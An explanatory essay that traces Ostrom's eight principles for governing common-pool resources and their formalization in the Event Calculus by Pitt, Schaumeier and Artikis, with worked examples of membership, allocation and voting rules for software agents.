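# Ostrom's principles for governing shared resources, formalized for self-organizing software agents

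## Shared resources, Ostrom's eight principles and software agents

A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, pasture or irrigation canal, is one that many people can draw on, where what one user takes is gone for the others and outsiders are hard to keep out. Economists often held that users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had avoided this, some of them for centuries, and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. Engineers later faced a version of the same problem in computer networks whose parts belong to different owners. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis used Ostrom's conditions as a design for such networks and wrote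 six of the eight as rules for software agents, which are programs that act and make requests on their owners' behalf.

### The pasture and the prisoners

Ostrom distinguishes the resource system, a stock, from the resource units people take from it. A groundwater basin is a system, and the cubic metres that farmers pump are its units. A renewable resource lasts as long as people withdraw no more, on average, than flows back in. A fishing ground is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it and the fish one person catches are no longer available to others. It is just as hard to keep people from using a weather forecast, but one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, so a forecast is a public good. Her examples of common-pool resources include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose units are processor time.

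Users of a shared resource do two things, which Ostrom calls appropriation (taking units of the resource) and provision (building the system and keeping it in repair). A farmer may be tempted to take too much water, and also to stay home on the day the others clean the canal.

The best-known argument that the temptation wins is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin. It describes herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore keeps adding animals. The others reason the same way, and the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

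Ostrom restates the story as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Two herders share a meadow that can feed *L* animals for a season. If each grazes *L*/2, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one of them grazes only *L*/2, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. A herder who overgrazes therefore earns 11 instead of 10 when the other is restrained, and 0 instead of −1 when he is not, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

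Hardin thought that only a coercive force outside the herders could stop the overgrazing, and many who accepted his story recommended either state control or private ownership. Ostrom's reply to the case for state control starts with an agency that fines each overgrazer 2 units. If the agency never errs, cheating on a restrained neighbour earns 9 instead of 11, and both herders hold back. But the agency may fine a cheat only with probability *y*, and mistakenly fine an honest herder with probability *x*. Cheating gains a herder 1 unit before fines and raises his expected fine by 2(*y* − *x*), so the fine deters him only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half. An agency that catches 70% of the cheats and wrongly fines 30% of the honest therefore doesn't deter overgrazing. The agency also costs money to run, which the simple version of the game leaves out.

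Her larger objection is to the metaphor. The prisoners sit in separate cells and cannot change the district attorney's game, whereas herders in one valley can talk and agree on a limit and on who will count the cows. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her lecture for the 2009 prize in economic sciences, Ostrom reports that simply letting people communicate reduces overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicts. Hardin later narrowed his claim in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, his entry in Econlib's encyclopedia, where he writes that an "unmanaged commons" inevitably ends in ruin, though this leaves open who should manage it.

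### The water court of Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, in eastern Spain, met in a monastery in May 1435 to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to the water, how they would share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, which officials they would elect and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Many of the customs were already old. Ostrom, relying on historians and field researchers, writes that the arrangement had certainly lasted 550 years and probably close to 1,000.

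Rain is scarce there and the river Turia is erratic. In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to its tail. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, with no time limit, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he misses his turn and waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first, whatever their place in the order, and the syndic decides how long each gate stays open. The syndic is the canal's chief executive, whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on that canal himself.

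Farmers can watch each other with almost no effort under this scheme, because the next in line is already standing by his gate and can see whether the man ahead of him is overrunning. Paid ditch-riders patrol the canals, the farmers watch the ditch-riders, and the syndic can lose his post if he handles the water unfairly. Disputes go to a court that meets on Thursday mornings outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. Its members are the syndics of seven canals, and a syndic takes no part in decisions involving his own canal. The court questions those concerned without lawyers, decides on the spot and sets the fine.

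Books of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby irrigation district with much the same structure. Accusations by guards and farmers there led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, and compares these 25,000 chances with roughly 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times the recorded rate would be low for farmers whose harvest could depend on one illegal watering. The fines were a few pennies at most.

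To explain why such small fines work, Ostrom borrows an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied taxpayers. Levi's idea is that most people will willingly follow a rule as long as they believe that others follow it too, because nobody wants to be the only one complying. On this account, the guard's visit discourages cheating and reassures everyone else that others aren't taking advantage of their restraint.

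### The eight principles

Ostrom looked first for particular rules that the lasting cases shared, and they shared none. Valencia ties water to the land and to a place in the queue. Alicante, further down the same coast, has a dam and sells water by the hour at a Sunday auction. Japanese mountain villages gave rights in the common forest to households, Swiss ones to individual citizens. So she moved up a level of generality, to conditions that very different rules could satisfy. In plain words, and in her order:

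1. Everyone knows who may draw on the resource and where the resource itself begins and ends.
2. The limits on when, where, how and how much people take suit local conditions, and they are in keeping with what people must put in as labour, materials or money.
3. Most of those who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
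5. Someone who breaks a rule can expect a penalty that depends on how serious the offence was and on its circumstances, and it comes from other users or from officials who answer to them.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the work of taking, maintaining, monitoring, enforcing, settling disputes and governing happens in several layers, with smaller bodies inside larger ones.

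Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and declined to claim that the principles were necessary conditions. She derived it from cases she had picked because they had lasted, and how well it holds up in other cases is a separate empirical question.

The wording of Ostrom's principles changed slightly when they were adopted in computing. Her second principle requires both a fit with the place and a balance between what people take and what they give. Pitt and colleagues restate it as a fit between the rules and the state of the local environment, and omit the balance. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, a later essay for general readers, Pitt and Diaconescu restate the seventh principle as saying that no external authority can overrule the members' rules. Ostrom had only observed that governments left the right to organise alone. The third principle also changes, from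 what "most" users *can* do in the villages she studied to what those affected *should* do. Ostrom's principles began as a description, but a designer needs instructions, so some shift from one to the other was probably unavoidable.

### Rules for changing rules

Ostrom defines an institution as a set of working rules that determine who may make decisions, what people may, must and must not do, and what consequences their actions have. Working rules are those that people know about and enforce, so they can include unwritten customs but not unknown or unenforced statutes.

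She sorts these rules into three levels. Operational-choice rules govern the daily use of the resource, such as when a farmer may open his gate, who patrols, and what the fine is. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional-choice rules settle who may take part in that process and how the group sets its collective-choice rules. In Valencia, the order of turns along a canal would be an operational rule. The procedure an elected committee uses to decide when to close the canal for repairs would be a collective-choice rule, and the rule that only owners of land with water rights may elect the committee looks constitutional.

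When people change a rule at one level, they temporarily treat the rules at the next level down as fixed. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which helps people plan, because they can do so only if most of the framework stays the same while they argue about one part of it. Ostrom compared the arrangement to computer languages nested one inside another. She described people without access to the deeper levels as stuck in a "single-tier world", where they can choose how to act within the rules but can't change them.

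In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) object that the standard engineering approach to online communities assumes one designer with unilateral control and offers little guidance on who should make design decisions. They argue that it lacks a "constitutional layer", meaning rules that let the people affected take part in changing the system. They think software makes this absence worse, because code applies rules literally and works badly in situations its author did not foresee.

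### Computer systems with nobody in charge

Some computer systems have no such designer once they are running. In a community energy system, houses with solar panels and small wind turbines pool the electricity they generate, because each house sometimes makes more than it needs and sometimes less. Software agents draw on the pool for the households. Pitt and Diaconescu use a system of this kind as an example. Wireless sensors in a network can similarly share battery power and memory, and computer owners can pool their processors.

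Pitt and colleagues call such systems open. Their components come from different makers, and nobody can guarantee how they will behave. The systems have no central controller, common goal or common knowledge, and decisions come too fast for a human operator to step in. A designer must expect some agents to break the rules, a few on purpose and others because of a fault or a lost message. In the energy example, an agent might draw more than its share, or promise power and then keep it for its own house. As in the herders' game, if the pool depends on what members put in, a selfish agent does best by contributing nothing while the rest contribute fully.

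Pitt and colleagues argue that neither of the standard remedies is available, because a privatised system is no longer open and a centralised one is no longer distributed. This is true by definition, and it only constrains a designer who wants to keep the system open and distributed. The owner of a data centre can simply install a scheduler. The argument is stronger for the row of houses, where nobody owns the whole system.

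The comparison with Valencia also has limits. Ostrom's farmers lived side by side for generations, expected their children to inherit the same plots and had reputations to protect. An agent of unknown origin may join a network for ten seconds and leave. It feels no shame when fined, and Pitt and Diaconescu point out that network components have no understanding of fairness. The network's written rules must therefore cover whatever the villages left to shared norms.

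### Being able, being allowed and having the power

Writing such rules for machines requires a distinction that people make without noticing, between being physically able to do something, being permitted to do it, and having the power to do it under an institution's rules. Suppose a club's rules forbid the chair to close a meeting before members have dealt with every item on the agenda. Anyone in the room can say "the meeting is closed", but only the chair can close the meeting by saying it, and it closes even if items remain. Pitt and colleagues, following earlier work by Jones and Sergot, use the term institutionalised power for this capacity, attached to a role, to create a fact within the institution by performing a designated act.

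If the chair declares the meeting closed with two items left, it is closed, even though she had no permission to close it and the members may well censure her. A member can also have permission without power. The treasurer may be free to say the same words, but saying them doesn't close the meeting.

In an electronic institution, the agent in the role of head has the power to allocate the resource. An allocation message from an ordinary member has no effect. Members have permission to take what the head allots them, but they may be physically able to take more. For example, an agent with a live connection to the pool can draw twice its allotment. Requesting and allocating are conventional acts, whereas contributing and taking are physical. Members can remove an agent's power immediately by changing a rule, because the power exists only under the rules. A rule change alone doesn't remove a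 physical capability, so members also need a switch or a lock, or monitoring and penalties that deter the agent's owner.

### The question Pitt and his colleagues asked

Jeremy Pitt and Julia Schaumeier of Imperial College London and Alexander Artikis of the research centre "Demokritos" in Athens published the paper in 2012. They wanted to know whether an open network short of resources can be treated as an institution for managing a common-pool resource, and whether Ostrom's principles, which she wrote in ordinary English, can be expressed in a formal logic of actions and their effects. If both were possible, a computer could run the formal version, and they could switch principles on and off in a simulated society of agents to test whether the principles are necessary and sufficient for the institution to last.

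The researchers cared more about whether the system for allocating resources would last than about whether it divided them most efficiently at any one moment. An allocation that gives an agent as much as possible today may exhaust the pool and leave that agent with nothing from tomorrow on. Their agents form an artificial society rather than a model of farmers, so an experiment on it tests an engineered system whose design borrows from the villages Ostrom studied.

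## Writing an institution as rules its members can change

Ostrom's principles are written in English and describe villages. Someone programming an electricity pool needs a stricter statement of them, because the programmer must decide in advance which messages have an effect. Pitt and colleagues describe four steps from an observed practice to a running model. First, someone studies the practice and writes a theory of it in ordinary language, as Ostrom did. Second, someone restates the theory in a calculus, meaning any system of symbols with fixed rules for manipulating them. Third, a programmer builds the calculus into a simulation with agents that act under its rules. Finally, the researchers run the simulation under controlled conditions and observe what happens. A theory is most likely to lose something in the second step, because anything the calculus has no symbol for is left out.

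### Events and the facts they create

The researchers chose the Event Calculus, a notation for reasoning about actions and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986. It deals in events, which happen at a point in time, and fluents, which are properties whose value can change over time, such as whether an agent is a member. Three expressions do most of the work:

- `Act happensAt T` means that an action occurs at time T.
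- `Act initiates F = V at T` means that the action, occurring at T, starts a period in which the fluent F has the value V.
- `F = V holdsAt T` means that F has the value V at time T.

The axiom for applying to an institution, with its variables spelled out, looks like this:

```
apply(Agent, Inst) initiates applied(Agent, Inst) = true at T
    ←  role_of(Agent, member, Inst) = false holdsAt T
```

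The arrow means "if". Under this rule, if an agent applies to an institution when it is not a member, it counts as having applied from then on.

A fluent keeps its value until an event changes it, so nobody has to write down what stays the same. If an agent applies at time 3 and nothing else happens until time 9, it still counts as an applicant at time 8. The numbers fix only the order of events, and the gap between 3 and 4 may be a millisecond or a day. Membership, office-holding, and each agent's powers, permissions and obligations are all fluents, so a program can work them out for any moment from a list of timed events.

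Members can change the rules because the choice of rule is also a fluent. The fluent `raMethod` records the institution's current method of allocating the resource. The program contains the axioms for every method from the start, and each applies only while `raMethod` has the matching value. When an event changes the value from "queue" to "ration", the queue axioms stop applying and the ration axioms start, without anyone rewriting the program.

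### The system and the single institution

The model of the whole system at a given time has four parts, written ⟨*A*, *I*, *L*, *d*⟩. *A* is the set of all agents, and *I* is the set of institutions they have formed. *L* is the changeable specification, meaning the rules and every setting members can choose, and *d* measures the distance between two settings.

Each institution has three parts, ⟨*M*, *l*, *ε*⟩. *M* is the set of its members. *l* is its specification instance, one complete setting of everything in the rules that can vary. *ε* is the local environment, made up of physical and institutional facts.

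For example, if 24 of the 30 houses on a street share a battery, the agents for all 30 houses are in *A*, and the agents for the 24 that share are in *M*. The amount of the resource available, *P*, is the charge in the battery, which is a physical fact. The institutional facts include that house 12's agent is the gatekeeper and that the members currently share by ration. A vote can replace the gatekeeper, but charging the battery takes a physical process such as solar generation. Much of the institution's work is keeping the physical and institutional facts consistent with each other.

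### Changing the rules while they run

The changeable specification comes from earlier work by one of the three researchers. In *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, Artikis (2010) worked out how agents could change the rules of a procedure while carrying it out. He used a different logical language, but the design carries over. In his example, only one agent at a time may hold a resource, and a chair decides which agent that is.

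Some of the rules are a permanent core. Members can change the rest, which are called degrees of freedom. The example has three. The chair can choose the next holder in four ways, such as at random or first come, first served. The same agent may get the resource at most 3, 6 or 9 times in a row. The holder may use the resource in any way, or only in the way it named when it applied. These options combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specification instances. In one of them, the chair allocates the resource first come, first served, no agent may get it more than three times in a row, and the holder may use it in any way.

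An ordinary participant can propose moving to another instance. The proposal counts only if it differs from the current rules, no vote on the same rules is already under way, and the proposed instance has whatever properties the designer requires. Artikis, for example, rules out three of the 24 instances because they give priority to agents asking for a particular use and then let them use the resource for something else. If another participant seconds the proposal and nobody objects, the change takes effect without a vote. If somebody objects, the two sides argue and the participants vote.

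The vote has rules too, such as whether it needs a simple or a two-thirds majority, and agents can change those by voting one level up. The regress has to stop somewhere, and in this example it stops at the third level, whose rules nobody can change.

Pitt and colleagues introduce the scheme with two degrees of freedom, one for admitting members and one for excluding them. Admission can depend on set conditions or on the gatekeeper's discretion. Exclusion can depend on a vote of the members, called a jury, or on one officer's discretion. These options combine into four specification instances, or 20 if the members can also choose among five methods of allocation.

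The later model uses only part of Artikis's scheme. Artikis decides whether a proposal may go through by considering how far the proposed instance is from the current one and how it would affect the system's overall performance. In the later model, every instance is equally far from every other, so distance has no effect. The researchers kept it as a placeholder for the difficulty of changing rules. Until the distances vary, members can replace all their methods as easily as one, whereas Ostrom found deeper rules harder to change.

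### Three levels, two of them filled in

Ostrom's three levels of rules map neatly onto this stack of procedures, which computer scientists call protocols.

| Ostrom's level | Level in the stack | What agents do there |
|---|---|---|
| Operational choice | Object protocol | Admit and exclude members, allocate the resource |
| Collective choice | Meta-protocol | Fill the offices, choose the methods |
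| Constitutional choice | Meta-meta-protocol | Nothing yet: the model defines no rules here |

Each level supplies an input to the one below. At the bottom, the head uses the members' demands and the current allocation method to work out who gets what. Members vote on the allocation method, and the head counts their votes using the current voting method. They also vote on the voting method, but the head and the method for counting those votes never change.

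Pitt and colleagues defend the two fixed points by citing Ostrom's remark about treating some rules as fixed while changing others. But her villagers could reconsider the fixed rules later, whereas the model never allows its two fixed points to change. The researchers acknowledge that in practice both the head and the voting method at the top would be open to change.

### Principle 1: who is in

An agent that applies becomes a member when the gatekeeper assigns it that role, and the assignment takes effect only if the gatekeeper has the power to make it. Under attribute-based admission, the gatekeeper has this power over an applicant that meets set conditions, such as a limit on past violations or a minimum time since the last one. Under discretionary admission, an application is enough to give the gatekeeper this power, and the gatekeeper decides by its own criteria whether to admit the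 applicant.

Exclusion works similarly. If it is discretionary, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member at any time; if it is by jury, the gatekeeper has that power only after a ballot has gone against the member. (The researchers' axioms give this power to the gatekeeper, but their description of the roles gives it to the monitor.) Even with this power, the gatekeeper has permission to exclude only a member whose penalties have reached the institution's threshold for expulsion.

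A gatekeeper with discretion can therefore expel a member that has done nothing wrong. The expulsion breaks the rules but still takes effect. A designer could move the threshold from the permission to the power, so that a wrongful expulsion would have no effect. This would be safer for the member but worse for the pool if an out-of-date record of offences kept the gatekeeper from expelling a cheat that was draining the battery. A drafter can write "the gatekeeper may expel repeat offenders" in English without noticing this choice, but has to make it explicitly when writing the rule in the calculus.

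### Principle 2: who gets what

In each round of sharing, the members demand resources, the head allocates them and the agents take them. An agent has the power to demand if it is a member, has not already made a demand in that round and is not under a sanction, so a demand from an outsider has no effect.

The method in force then determines what the head can allocate. Under the queue, the head grants demands in full, in order, until one exceeds what is left in the pool. That agent and those after it get nothing. Under the ration, an agent that demands *R* when the ration is *r* gets the smaller of the two. In their simulation, Pitt and colleagues set the ration by dividing the pool by the number of agents that made demands.

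Suppose the battery holds 60 units and four agents ask for 100 between them. The ration is 60 ÷ 4 = 15.

| Order of asking | Demand | Queue | Ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 55 |

The queue fully satisfies three agents and leaves the fourth with nothing. The ration gives everyone something, but fully satisfies only the agent that asked for little and leaves 5 units in the battery. The queue's result also depends on the order in which the agents happen to ask. If they had asked in the opposite order, the first would have got its 40 units, the next demand of 30 would have exceeded what was left, and three agents would have got nothing while 20 units sat unused. When the battery holds enough to meet every demand, the queue does no harm and no one has to calculate rations.

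### Why a right to a share needs a duty on the head

Suppose the institution had only the rules described so far. A member makes a valid demand for 10 units, and the head has the power to allocate them. If the head does nothing, it breaks no rule, because it doesn't have to use its power. The member is permitted to take its allotment, but the head hasn't allotted it any units.

Pitt and colleagues, following Firozabadi and Sergot, conclude that permissions and prohibitions are too weak for this case and that the rules need a notion of entitlement. If an agent is entitled to a resource, it *should* get it, so another agent must be obliged to provide it. Their axiom obliges the head to allocate the resource under the same conditions that give it the power to do so. A head that ignores a valid demand therefore breaches its obligation, and another agent can establish this from the record.

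This obligation lacks the deadline and the penalty it needs to have force. Without a deadline, a head can always claim that it was about to allocate. Artikis notes that such obligations should have a time limit, but leaves the limits out of his own example to keep it short. His rules record a sanction against a chair who assigns the resource when forbidden to. The published axioms of the later model count it as an offence when a member takes too much, but not when a head fails to allocate.

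The model also treats applicants differently from members. Pitt and colleagues describe attribute-based admission as automatic for anyone who meets the conditions, but the axioms only empower the gatekeeper to admit such an applicant and don't oblige it to. A gatekeeper could therefore leave a fully qualified house waiting forever without breaking any rule. If admission is meant to be a right, admitting qualified applicants must be written as a duty, like the head's duty to allocate.

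### What the translation keeps and what it loses

In their abstract and conclusion, Pitt and colleagues claim a "complete axiomatisation" of six of the eight principles. In the body of the paper they call it "indicative", because other formalisations are possible, and they omit several axioms that resemble the printed ones. "Indicative" is more accurate, since a system that ran the axioms exactly as printed would soon get stuck. An agent has the power to demand only while its recorded demand is zero, and no printed axiom resets the record at the end of a round, so each agent could make only one demand. The printed queue adds each new demand to the front of the list and also serves from the front, so the newest demand is served first. The head's power and duty to grant a queued demand don't depend on how much is left in the pool, so the head can be obliged to allocate more electricity than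 the pool contains.

A competent programmer could fix all of these problems in an afternoon, and they don't count against the idea that the principles can be written in logic. But they show how much readers of the English version fill in without noticing.

The loss of fit between rules and local conditions is more serious. The restated second principle had already dropped the balance between taking and giving, and the axioms narrow what remained. Ostrom's own wording, quoted in *An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (Corneli, 2016), covered rules about "time, place, technology, and/or quantity of resource units", but the axioms deal mainly with quantity. They make the allocation method changeable but don't require it to suit the state of the pool, so members could keep using the queue through a long drought without violating any axiom.

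Pitt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the members to vote for a suitable method under the third principle. That is a reasonable reading of Ostrom, whose farmers presumably had fitting rules because they made the rules themselves. But it leaves the second principle with little content of its own in the model. It amounts to the procedure for demanding and allocating resources, which the researchers remove when they switch Principle 2 off in their simulation.

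The formalization also narrows the first principle. The axioms carefully define the limits of the group, but they represent the resource only as a number, *P*. This is harmless for a battery, but neighbours may pump groundwater from the same basin without knowing it, and finding the basin's boundaries can be the hardest part of governing it.

Translating the principles into axioms shows clearly how much they depend on one another. The power to demand depends on membership (Principle 1) and on the absence of a sanction (Principle 5). Permission to exclude a member also depends on Principle 5. Ostrom lists the principles separately, but their axioms share fluents, so an experimenter who removes one principle also changes how the others work.

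Members of a "self-organising" institution have less freedom than the phrase tends to suggest. They can move among the specification instances, but a designer wrote all of them beforehand. If the designer provided five ways to allocate water, the members can vote for any of the five but cannot invent a sixth. Valencia's farmers had a separate rule for severe droughts, which somebody had to devise. In Ostrom's terms, the agents have more than one tier of rules, but the designer chose the contents of the upper tier. Fixing the set of instances in advance does let the designer check each one for contradictions before the system starts.

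Letting members add their own rules would require two things that were lacking in 2012. The first is speed. Each round produced too many events for Pitt and colleagues to run their axioms directly, so they recoded the axioms by hand as C++ functions. They suggested a more efficient version of the Event Calculus as one remedy. The Run-Time Event Calculus is now such a version, and it can process a continuous stream of agents' messages.

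The other is a way to write axioms without training in logic. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) gave language models the notation, a list of the possible actions and a plain description of each rule, then asked for the axioms without making any corrections. They tried this on procedures for voting, negotiation and argument, and compared the results with axioms that experts had written. They report high accuracy, and for some descriptions the generated axioms matched the experts' exactly.

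Writing the descriptions took some skill, though. Kouvaras and colleagues found that it helped to number the separate cases in a rule and to warn the model when a definition would come later. Without such a warning, models tended to produce inconsistent rules. Ostrom's principles would need many of these warnings because they share fluents. The researchers were also describing rules that already existed. It would be harder for members of a running institution to describe a new rule well enough to be governed by the result, and a mistake would take effect as soon as they adopted the rule.

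## Voting on the rules

Under the axioms, members vote to choose an allocation method that suits the state of the pool. Pitt and colleagues had already used voting in a wireless network whose battery-powered devices have to agree on a level of security. Stronger security takes more computation, which drains the batteries faster, so a network that guards too heavily against a battery-exhaustion attack that never comes can exhaust its own batteries. The right level depends on how much energy is left and how serious the threat looks, and the devices can settle on it by exchanging opinions and then voting. Members of an electricity pool face a similar decision when they choose between the queue and the ration.

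### The power to vote and the duty to declare

Pitt and colleagues adopt an account of enfranchisement from *Voting in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt, Kamara and colleagues, 2006), in which an agent that has a vote has both a right and an entitlement. The right includes the power to vote, and the entitlement includes a mechanism that counts the vote as the agent cast it and a duty on some office-holder to declare the correct result. The entitlement is needed because, if members had only the power to vote, the head could discard their votes and announce its own favourite without breaking any rule. The power to demand electricity has the same weakness unless the head has a duty to allocate it.

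The axiom for the power to vote, with its variables spelled out and ∧ meaning "and", looks like this:

```
pow(Agent, vote(Agent, Choice, Motion, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ←  status(Motion, Inst) = open holdsAt T
    ∧  role_of(Agent, member, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  voted(Motion, Inst) = Voters holdsAt T
    ∧  Agent is not in Voters
```

An agent can vote if it is a member, it hasn't voted yet and the ballot is open. A member under a sanction loses the power to demand electricity but keeps its vote, even on the rule it broke, until the gatekeeper excludes it.

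The axiom restricts the vote to members, whereas Ostrom's third principle, as Frey and colleagues word it, is about the individuals affected by the everyday rules. The axiom is broader in one way, because it covers every member, while Ostrom's principle covers only most of the affected individuals. But it leaves out people outside the institution, whom the rules can also affect. On the street where 24 of the 30 houses share a battery, those 24 households vote on how to admit newcomers, and a household that has been waiting a year to join has no say. Under discretionary admission, the gatekeeper also decides who can vote next time.

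When an agent votes, the program records the agent's choice in one list and its name in a separate, sorted list. Nobody can match names to choices from the two lists, so the ballot is private as long as nobody else sees the voting messages.

Once the ballot closes, the head acquires a duty:

```
obl(Head, declare(Head, Winner, Motion, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ←  role_of(Head, head, Inst) = true holdsAt T
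    ∧  status(Motion, Inst) = closed holdsAt T
    ∧  vote_q(Motion, Inst) = Votes holdsAt T
    ∧  wdMethod(Motion, Inst) = Method holdsAt T
    ∧  winner_determination(Method, Votes, Winner)
```

Here `vote_q` is the list of votes and `wdMethod` is the counting method in force for this motion. The head must declare the option that wins those votes under that method.

### Two votes for rationing

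Pitt and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an institution of three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*. Agent *c* is the head. The members currently share resources by queue, and the counting method is plurality, so the option with the most votes wins.

| Time | Event | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* opens a ballot on the allocation method | *a* and *b* gain the power to vote |
| 2 | *a* votes for the ration | One vote on the list; *a* can't vote again |
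| 3 | *b* votes for the ration | Two votes on the list; *b* can't vote again |
| 4 | *c* closes the ballot | *c* must declare the ration the winner |
| 5 | *c* declares the ration the winner | The allocation method becomes the ration |

The method changes only at time 5. Between times 4 and 5 the result is already certain, but the queue remains in force, because the event that changes the rule is the declaration:

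```
declare(Head, Winner, Motion, Inst) initiates Motion(Inst) = Winner at T
    ←  pow(Head, declare(Head, Winner, Motion, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
```

The motion is a variable, so this axiom works for a vote on any of the changeable methods.

The example works partly because the votes arrive one after the other. If *a* and *b* both voted at time 2, the counting axiom would add each vote to the earlier list, and the new list would contain one vote for the ration instead of two. A program therefore has to put simultaneous votes in order before counting them. If *b* had voted for the queue, the vote would have been tied, and the printed axioms don't specify what the head must then declare. The fuller procedure that Pitt and colleagues formalized in 2006, based on the meeting manual *Robert's Rules of Order*, covers the chair's casting vote.

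Agents *a* and *b* voted for "ration", but the axiom for allocating by ration needs a number, such as 15 units. No axiom for the second or third principle gives anyone the power to set that number. A formula sets it in the later simulation. If the head set it instead, the members would have chosen to ration but left the head to decide how much each of them could get.

### Putting the counting method to a vote

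Members can also vote on how the head counts their votes, and the counting method can determine which option wins. Suppose nine members rank three ways of sharing the battery: the queue, the ration, and priority, which serves certain agents before others.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | queue | ration | priority |
| 3 | ration | priority | queue |
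| 2 | priority | ration | queue |

The queue wins under plurality voting with four first choices, although the other five members rank it last. In a runoff, the two leading options go to a second count, and the ration beats the queue five to four. The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so the ration gets 12 points, the queue 8 and priority 7.

The five who dislike the queue should therefore try to change the counting method first. The head opens a ballot on `wdMethod`, the counting method used to choose the allocation method. Five members vote for a runoff and four for plurality, so the head declares the runoff the winner. The nine members then vote on the allocation method by runoff and, with the same preferences as before, choose the ration.

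The vote on the counting method uses *k*, the model's only permanent counting method, which is a simple majority in this example. If the designer had required two-thirds, the four could have kept plurality and therefore the queue.

In the model, members can vote to change how they choose among the sharing rules. Pitt and colleagues call this *modifying* a rule, as opposed to *selecting* one. That is an odd use of "modify", because the vote leaves the sharing rules themselves unchanged, whereas a farmer who wants to modify a rule about water turns presumably wants to change the turns.

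### When the head declares the wrong result

Suppose that *a* and *b* vote for the ration, as before, and at time 5 the head declares that priority has won. The head has broken its duty, and anyone with access to the votes and the counting method can prove it. But the declaration still changes the rule if the head has the power to make it. Pitt and colleagues give no axiom for that power, so a programmer has to supply one, and can do so in two ways.

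One way is to attach the power to the office. The head can declare any result once the ballot has closed:

```
pow(Head, declare(Head, Result, Motion, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ←  role_of(Head, head, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  status(Motion, Inst) = closed holdsAt T
```

The other way is to add the last three conditions of the head's duty to the conditions of its power, so that it has the power to declare only the result that the votes and the counting method yield. A false declaration then has no effect, like a demand from an outsider.

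| What the head does at time 5 | Method in force if any declared result takes effect | Method in force if only the correct result takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the ration | ration | ration |
| Declares priority | priority | queue |
| Declares the queue | queue | queue |
| Declares nothing | queue | queue |

If only the correct result takes effect, the head can't impose a method that nobody voted for, but it can still veto the winner. In the last two rows, a head that prefers the old method can keep it under either axiom by lying or staying silent, because the ration comes into force only when the head declares it. A designer could remove this veto by making the winner take effect automatically when the ballot closes, so that the declaration is only an announcement. The head would still have considerable power, because it would decide when to open and close ballots.

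When any declared result takes effect, every member knows which rule applies once it has heard the declaration, and nobody has to recount. Suppose the head miscounts because it lost one message, declares priority, and nobody notices for a week. The members have spent a week under the wrong rule, but their allocations were valid and they can vote again. If only the correct result could take effect, the queue would have been in force the whole time. The head would have had no power to allocate by priority, so the week's allocations would be void, and every member that drew on the battery would have taken electricity that nobody had validly allotted to it. Members could avoid this by checking each count themselves, but then they would all need to see the votes.

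It isn't clear which version the researchers had in mind. They write that the duty exists so that the head declares the outcome correctly, which suggests that the head is able to declare a false one. That reading would also fit their general separation of power from permission. But for expulsion by jury, they make the gatekeeper's power to exclude a member depend on the votes themselves, not on anyone's announcement of them. There may be a good reason for the difference, since a household can put up with the wrong sharing method until the next ballot, but one wrongly cut off from the battery loses both its electricity and its vote on whether to come back.

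If the power is attached to the office, it should at least end with its first use. Otherwise the head could declare the ration, then priority, then the queue, all after a single closed ballot. The published axioms also set no penalty for a false declaration, just as they set none for a failure to allocate, although the entitlement that makes a vote worth having depends on the head declaring the result correctly.

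### A simulation with elected officers

In 2011, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Coordination, Conventions and the Self-organisation of Sustainable Institutions*, simulated agents that vote on who runs their group and on how it admits and expels members. (Pitt and others later used the name natural justice for this pairing of clear membership with a say in the rules.) The agents don't ask for shares of a pool. They decide how much to put into one, in a standard exercise called the linear public good game. Each of the *n* agents in a group has one unit and contributes some part of it, *r*, between 0 and 1. Agent *i* then earns

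```
u_i  =  (a/n) · (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)  +  b · (1 − r_i)
```

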